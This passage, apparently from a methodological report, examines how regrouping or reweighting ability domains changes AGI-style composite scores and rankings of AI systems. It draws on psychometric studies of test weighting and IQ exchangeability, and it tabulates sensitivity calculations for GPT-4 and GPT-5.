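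Researchers could also compare lists of abilities by how well they predict performance. Kearns hid each puzzle type in turn and used factors from the others to predict scores on it, including those of the best-performing models. For those top models, factors that allowed for size and measurement error predicted better than principal components on 12 of 19 puzzle types, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant. A similar test could compare how well human domains and AI-derived factors predict AI performance on the work people do. If the human domains better predicted where systems fail, there would be a practical reason to keep them even if they didn't match the correlations among AI systems. If they predicted worse, their defenders could still define "human-level" as having the abilities humans have, and data about AI couldn't refute a choice of definition.

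## Whether regrouping changes rankings or only the distance to AGI

A list of abilities with doubtful boundaries could still be useful if every reasonable list ranked AI systems in the same order. When people take mental tests, totals that weight abilities quite differently rank them almost identically, so it would hardly matter whether a psychologist counted memory once or twice.

### Why weights rarely change the order

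The statistician Samuel Wilks established the general result in 1938, in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. As Wainer (1976) summarises it in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, almost any combination of tests gives the same prediction if there are enough of them, they all correlate positively, and a higher score on each points towards a better result. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies this to employers and others who pick the highest scorers from a list, and concludes that their choice of weights makes almost no difference to the ranking.

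The reason is that positively correlated tests have something in common, which goes into the total at full strength whatever the weights are. The weights affect only what is peculiar to each test, and much of that cancels out. Suppose there are k equally variable abilities and every pair correlates at r. An equal-weight total and a total with other weights, which also add up to 1, then have

correlation = √( (r + (1 − r) / k) ÷ (r + (1 − r) × sum of squared weights) ).

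Merging two of ten equally weighted abilities gives those two a weight of 1/18 each and the other eight 1/9 each. If the abilities correlate at 0.5, the old and new totals correlate at 0.998, and only about 2% of pairs of people would swap order. Switching to Carroll's eight abilities would move a quarter of the weight, but the new total would still correlate at 0.98 with the original, and about 6% of pairs would swap order. These figures were calculated for this report, and the percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve.

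Wainer also estimated how much accuracy a researcher loses by using equal weights instead of the best ones to predict something like exam results. He assumed that the best weights were spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 and replaced them all with 0.5. For k uncorrelated tests, he put the expected loss below k/96 of the variation in results. This bound seems too low by a factor of two, because the average squared distance from 0.5 over that range is 0.5² / 12 = 1/48 (own calculation). For three tests, the expected loss would then be below about 6% instead of 3%, which is still modest. Equal weights also tend to lose less accuracy on new groups of people, because they aren't fitted to the quirks of one sample.

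### Order and distance

Wainer limited his advice to prediction, which he said usually means relative prediction in the behavioural sciences, such as which of two applicants will do better. A correlation can't show how far anyone is from a fixed standard, because it doesn't depend on how high the scores are.

Psychologists rarely have to worry about how regrouping affects average scores. Test publishers set the average on each ability to 100, so an average person scores 100 however the abilities are grouped. The AGI Score measures systems against a fixed human standard, and both systems with published scores fall far short of it on some of the same abilities. The merger barely changes how people rank, but it raises GPT-5's total by four points.

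The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that compare countries, treats ranking and distance to a reference as separate ways of putting scores on a common scale. A ranking shows a country's position relative to others but not its absolute level. Distance to a reference shows how far a country is from a target, such as a cut in carbon emissions. The AGI Score measures distance to a reference, so evidence that rankings are stable doesn't show that its percentages are stable too.

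According to the handbook, one strength of factor analysis is that it gives the largest loadings to the indicators that vary most between countries, since indicators that are similar everywhere can't account for differences in performance. This makes sense for comparing countries, but a measure of the distance from AGI built this way would give no weight to long-term memory storage, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on it.

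Splitting storage into three equally weighted domains lowers the total of any system that scores zero on storage by a sixth, because its points from the other nine domains are divided by twelve instead of ten. GPT-5 falls from 57% to 47.5% and GPT-4 from 27% to 22.5% (own arithmetic). Since all such systems fall by the same proportion, their ranking stays the same, but they all look further from AGI.

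### People with uneven profiles

Even among people, stable rankings depend on most profiles being fairly even. In the ten-ability example, merging two abilities typically changes a person's IQ by about one point. But suppose someone is average on eight abilities and three standard deviations below average on storage and retrieval, perhaps after a brain injury. Merging those two would raise this person's IQ from about 88 to 93 (own calculation, with IQ rescaled each time to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15).

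Actual IQs vary more than this between test batteries. Floyd, Clark and Shadish (2008), in *The Exchangeability of IQs*, studied schoolchildren and undergraduates who had taken more than one battery. They concluded that about one person in four can expect an IQ more than ten points higher or lower on another battery. Irby (2011), in *Exchangeability of Brief and Abbreviated Intelligence Tests*, reports that their study covered seven tests and six samples, four of which had 150, 135, 116 and 83 children. The last two of these shared many of the same children.

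Floyd and his co-authors divided the variation in IQs by its source. In five of the six samples, less than 4% came from one test giving generally higher scores than another. More came from a mixture of measurement error and particular people doing better on particular tests, which accounted for over 20% in nine of eleven comparisons. They also calculated how well an IQ from one test could replace an IQ from another, on a scale where 1 means perfectly. The average was 0.73 for pairs of tests, and the one comparison of three tests gave 0.53.

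Measurement error alone doesn't seem to explain these differences. If each IQ had a reliability of 0.95, error would make a person's two IQs differ by more than ten points in only 3% or 4% of cases (own arithmetic). Regrouping is probably also a small part of the explanation, since even switching to Carroll's list in the ten-ability example would move almost nobody by ten points. Irby lists other causes, including norms from different years and tests that are too easy to separate high scorers. Batteries also require different kinds of answers, so a child who speaks well but works slowly with a pencil may do better on one than another.

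Irby and Floyd (2017), in *The exchangeability of brief intelligence tests for children with intellectual giftedness*, used more than one examiner to separate some of these causes. The examiners made little difference, but about a third of the variation in IQs came from particular children doing better on particular tests. This is roughly what we would expect from children with uneven abilities, though the tests differed in content as well as in how they grouped that content.

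The WISC has the same complication, because the edition that went from four broad scores to five also changed some tests and updated the norms. Suppose a psychologist simply averaged the broad scores, which isn't how the publisher calculates IQ. A child who scored 80 in perceptual reasoning and 100 in everything else would average 95 on the fourth edition. If the child then scored 80 in both of the abilities that replaced perceptual reasoning and 100 in the rest, the average on the fifth edition would be 92 (own arithmetic). A real child's change between editions could also reflect the new tests and norms, so a researcher has to rescore the same answers under both lists to isolate the effect of grouping.

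Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) later found, in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests*, that the batteries agree much better about general ability than individual IQs suggest. They estimated a general factor for each battery and compared pairs of batteries in five samples. The correlations between these factors ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. They allow for measurement error, so they describe how people would rank on the underlying factor, not how closely two actual IQs would match. This is good support for Wilks's result, because the batteries had different tests and between three and six broad abilities.

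The broad abilities matched less reliably. With general ability removed, visual processing correlated at 0.94 between some pairs of batteries but at 0.34 between the WISC's third edition and the Woodcock–Johnson. In another pair, the correlation wasn't clearly different from zero. Floyd, Bergeron and colleagues (2005) had already found that most broad-ability scores were less interchangeable than psychologists might assume, in *Are Cattell-Horn-Carroll broad ability composite scores exchangeable across batteries?* Two profiles can therefore use the same heading for rather different things, even when the overall rankings agree.

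### When two systems change places

GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no list that keeps those domains whole could put GPT-4 ahead. Regrouping can change the ranking when each system is better in some domains. For example, a hypothetical system that scored 55% in every domain would total 55% under any grouping. GPT-5 would beat it on the published list, with 57%, but lose on Carroll's eight abilities, with 48%. GPT-5 would also lose if storage were split into two domains, which would lower its score to 52% (own arithmetic).

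The rival is hypothetical, and its perfectly even profile makes the comparison especially sensitive. But people most want a measure of progress to rank competing systems when those systems have different strengths. McClelland's (1978) *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* makes this objection to using Wilks's result in decisions. A graduate admissions committee needs a formula when one applicant has better grades and another has better test scores, not when one applicant is much better on both. Even if grades and test scores correlate positively among all applicants, they correlate negatively among those whom nobody else beats on both.

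For two attributes that correlate at r, let w be the weight that someone really gives the first and 1 − w the weight for the second. Equal weights then reproduce this share of the variation in that person's judgments:

share = (1 + r) ÷ (2 × (1 − 2(1 − r) × w × (1 − w))).

If two attributes are unrelated and one matters three times as much as the other, equally weighted scores explain 80% of the variance in correctly weighted scores, which is fairly good. McClelland finds that this share drops to about 12% if the attributes correlate at −0.93. At that correlation, ignoring the less important attribute works better than weighting both equally, as long as the more important one deserves more than 58% of the weight.

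McClelland's examples include choosing ammunition for the Denver police. Bullets that were better at stopping a suspect were also more likely to cause severe injury or death, so stopping power and a low risk of injury correlated at −0.98. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* presents evidence that equal weights are quite robust for prediction, and discusses using them for this same decision. By McClelland's formula, equal weights would reproduce only about 20% of the variation in the judgments of someone who weighted the two qualities 60% and 40% (own arithmetic). The decision seems to depend mostly on which quality matters more, so weighting them equally by default isn't much help.

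Ten abilities can't all trade off this strongly, because the variance of their total can't be negative, which keeps their average correlation from falling below −0.11. But even a slight trade-off makes the grouping important. The table uses the correlation formula for ten abilities and gives the share of pairs that would change places in brackets (own calculations).

| Correlation between abilities | Two of the ten merged | Carroll's eight |
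|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 (2%) | 0.98 (6%) |
| 0.25 | 0.99 (3%) | 0.96 (9%) |
| 0 | 0.98 (7%) | 0.85 (18%) |
| −0.1 | 0.80 (20%) | 0.44 (36%) |

A leaderboard that includes both small and large models is probably closer to the top of the table. For example, the puzzle scores that Kearns analysed had an average correlation of 0.64. Leading systems from rival companies may be closer to the bottom, though nobody has published enough scores on the ten domains to check. McClelland's argument gives some reason to expect this, since a system that is worse than a rival at everything isn't a contender for first place.

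### Stable rankings on an AI rubric

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports a case in which the weights made little difference. A global bank's innovation laboratory compared ten platforms for building AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software. After watching demonstrations, a panel rated each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, such as memory, planning and ease of use. With the dimensions weighted equally, the totals fell into three tiers.

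Ali and colleagues then tried two other sets of weights, one favouring explainability and the other favouring ease of use. No platform changed tier, although some changed places within a tier. For instance, the AI company Writer had been tied with Microsoft but moved ahead when ease of use was given more weight.

This is weaker evidence for the rubric than it seems. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely ratings move together, was 0.98, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.84 between the dimensions (own calculation). Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good demonstration raised a platform's ratings on every dimension. They estimate that the panel measured about one and a half distinct dimensions instead of nine. If so, the weights made little difference because the categories overlapped so much.

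Regrouping the ratings is a harsher test than reweighting them did provide. Ease of use was the only dimension that didn't closely follow the total. If the other eight dimensions were merged into one category and ease of use formed a second, the same five platforms would still lead, but Microsoft would fall from joint third to fifth, with its average rating dropping from 7.0 to 6.1 out of 10. The gap between the second tier and Portia AI, the better of the two platforms in the third tier, would shrink from about half a point to less than a tenth of a point (own arithmetic). So even in this harsher test, regrouping changes a platform's distance from full marks more readily than it changes which platforms lead.

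A benchmark can also fix each category's weight regardless of how many tests the category contains. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. It has 129 criteria in 12 categories, but only 105 to 126 apply to any one task. Each category keeps the same weight in every task, so adding five formatting checks would reduce the weight of each existing formatting check and leave the category's total weight unchanged. Splitting a category in two would still require a decision about how to divide its weight.

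Its main result is a pass rate. To pass a task, an agent has to get the final calculations right and stay within a small allowance of violations at each level of importance. The best agent passes 16% of the tasks. Moving a criterion to another category doesn't change this rate unless the criterion's importance level also changes, but adding criteria can lower it if the allowance stays the same.

### Publishing results for several lists

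People who build indices of countries have long dealt with uneven groups and overlapping indicators. *Chapter 6 Weights*, a guide to weighting, uses an index with 27 indicators grouped into pillars. If all indicators are weighted equally, pillars with more indicators get more weight, and correlated indicators may lead to double counting. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises developers to consider whether their weights should account for correlations, and to remember that they'll have to explain the weights to readers.

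The OECD handbook recommends checking statistically whether an index's dimensions are balanced, and revising the indicators if they aren't. It advises against such analyses when there are few cases relative to the number of indicators, and warns that correlations may not represent an indicator's real influence. Official AGI Scores cover only two systems and ten domains, so this check isn't possible yet.

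In 2005, Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola, who later co-wrote the handbook, proposed treating the choices behind an index as uncertain. They recalculated a United Nations index of countries' technological achievement for many combinations of these choices, then examined how much the results varied and which choices caused the variation.

One can do a small version of this for GPT-5 by varying three grouping choices. Long-term memory can be one domain or two. Speed can be one domain, two (test speed and reaction speed) or three (with movement speed separate). Knowledge, literacy and mathematics can stay separate or merge into one, much as they do on Carroll's list. Together, these choices give twelve lists (own arithmetic).

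| Long-term memory | Speed | Academic domains separate | Academic domains merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two domains | One domain | 57.0 | 47.1 |
| Two domains | Two domains | 54.5 | 45.2 |
| Two domains | Three domains | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| One domain | One domain | 61.1 | 51.0 |
| One domain | Two domains | 58.0 | 48.3 |
| One domain | Three domains | 52.7 | 43.0 |

The totals run from 41% to 61%, a range about twice as wide as the sample range Reynolds gave for changes in weights alone. Merging the academic domains lowers the total by about ten points on average, and dividing speed into three lowers it by about seven. Merging storage and retrieval raises it by only about three points, although psychologists have argued over that boundary more than the other two.

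GPT-4's totals on the same lists run from 18% to 28%, so even GPT-5's lowest total is higher than GPT-4's highest. Against the hypothetical rival that scores 55% in every domain, GPT-5 is ahead on only three of the twelve lists. The lists aren't equally plausible, and someone could easily add more, so this count doesn't mean the rival has a 75% chance of being better. For instance, most psychologists would hesitate to put mathematics and reading under one heading, and all three of GPT-5's wins come from lists that separate them.
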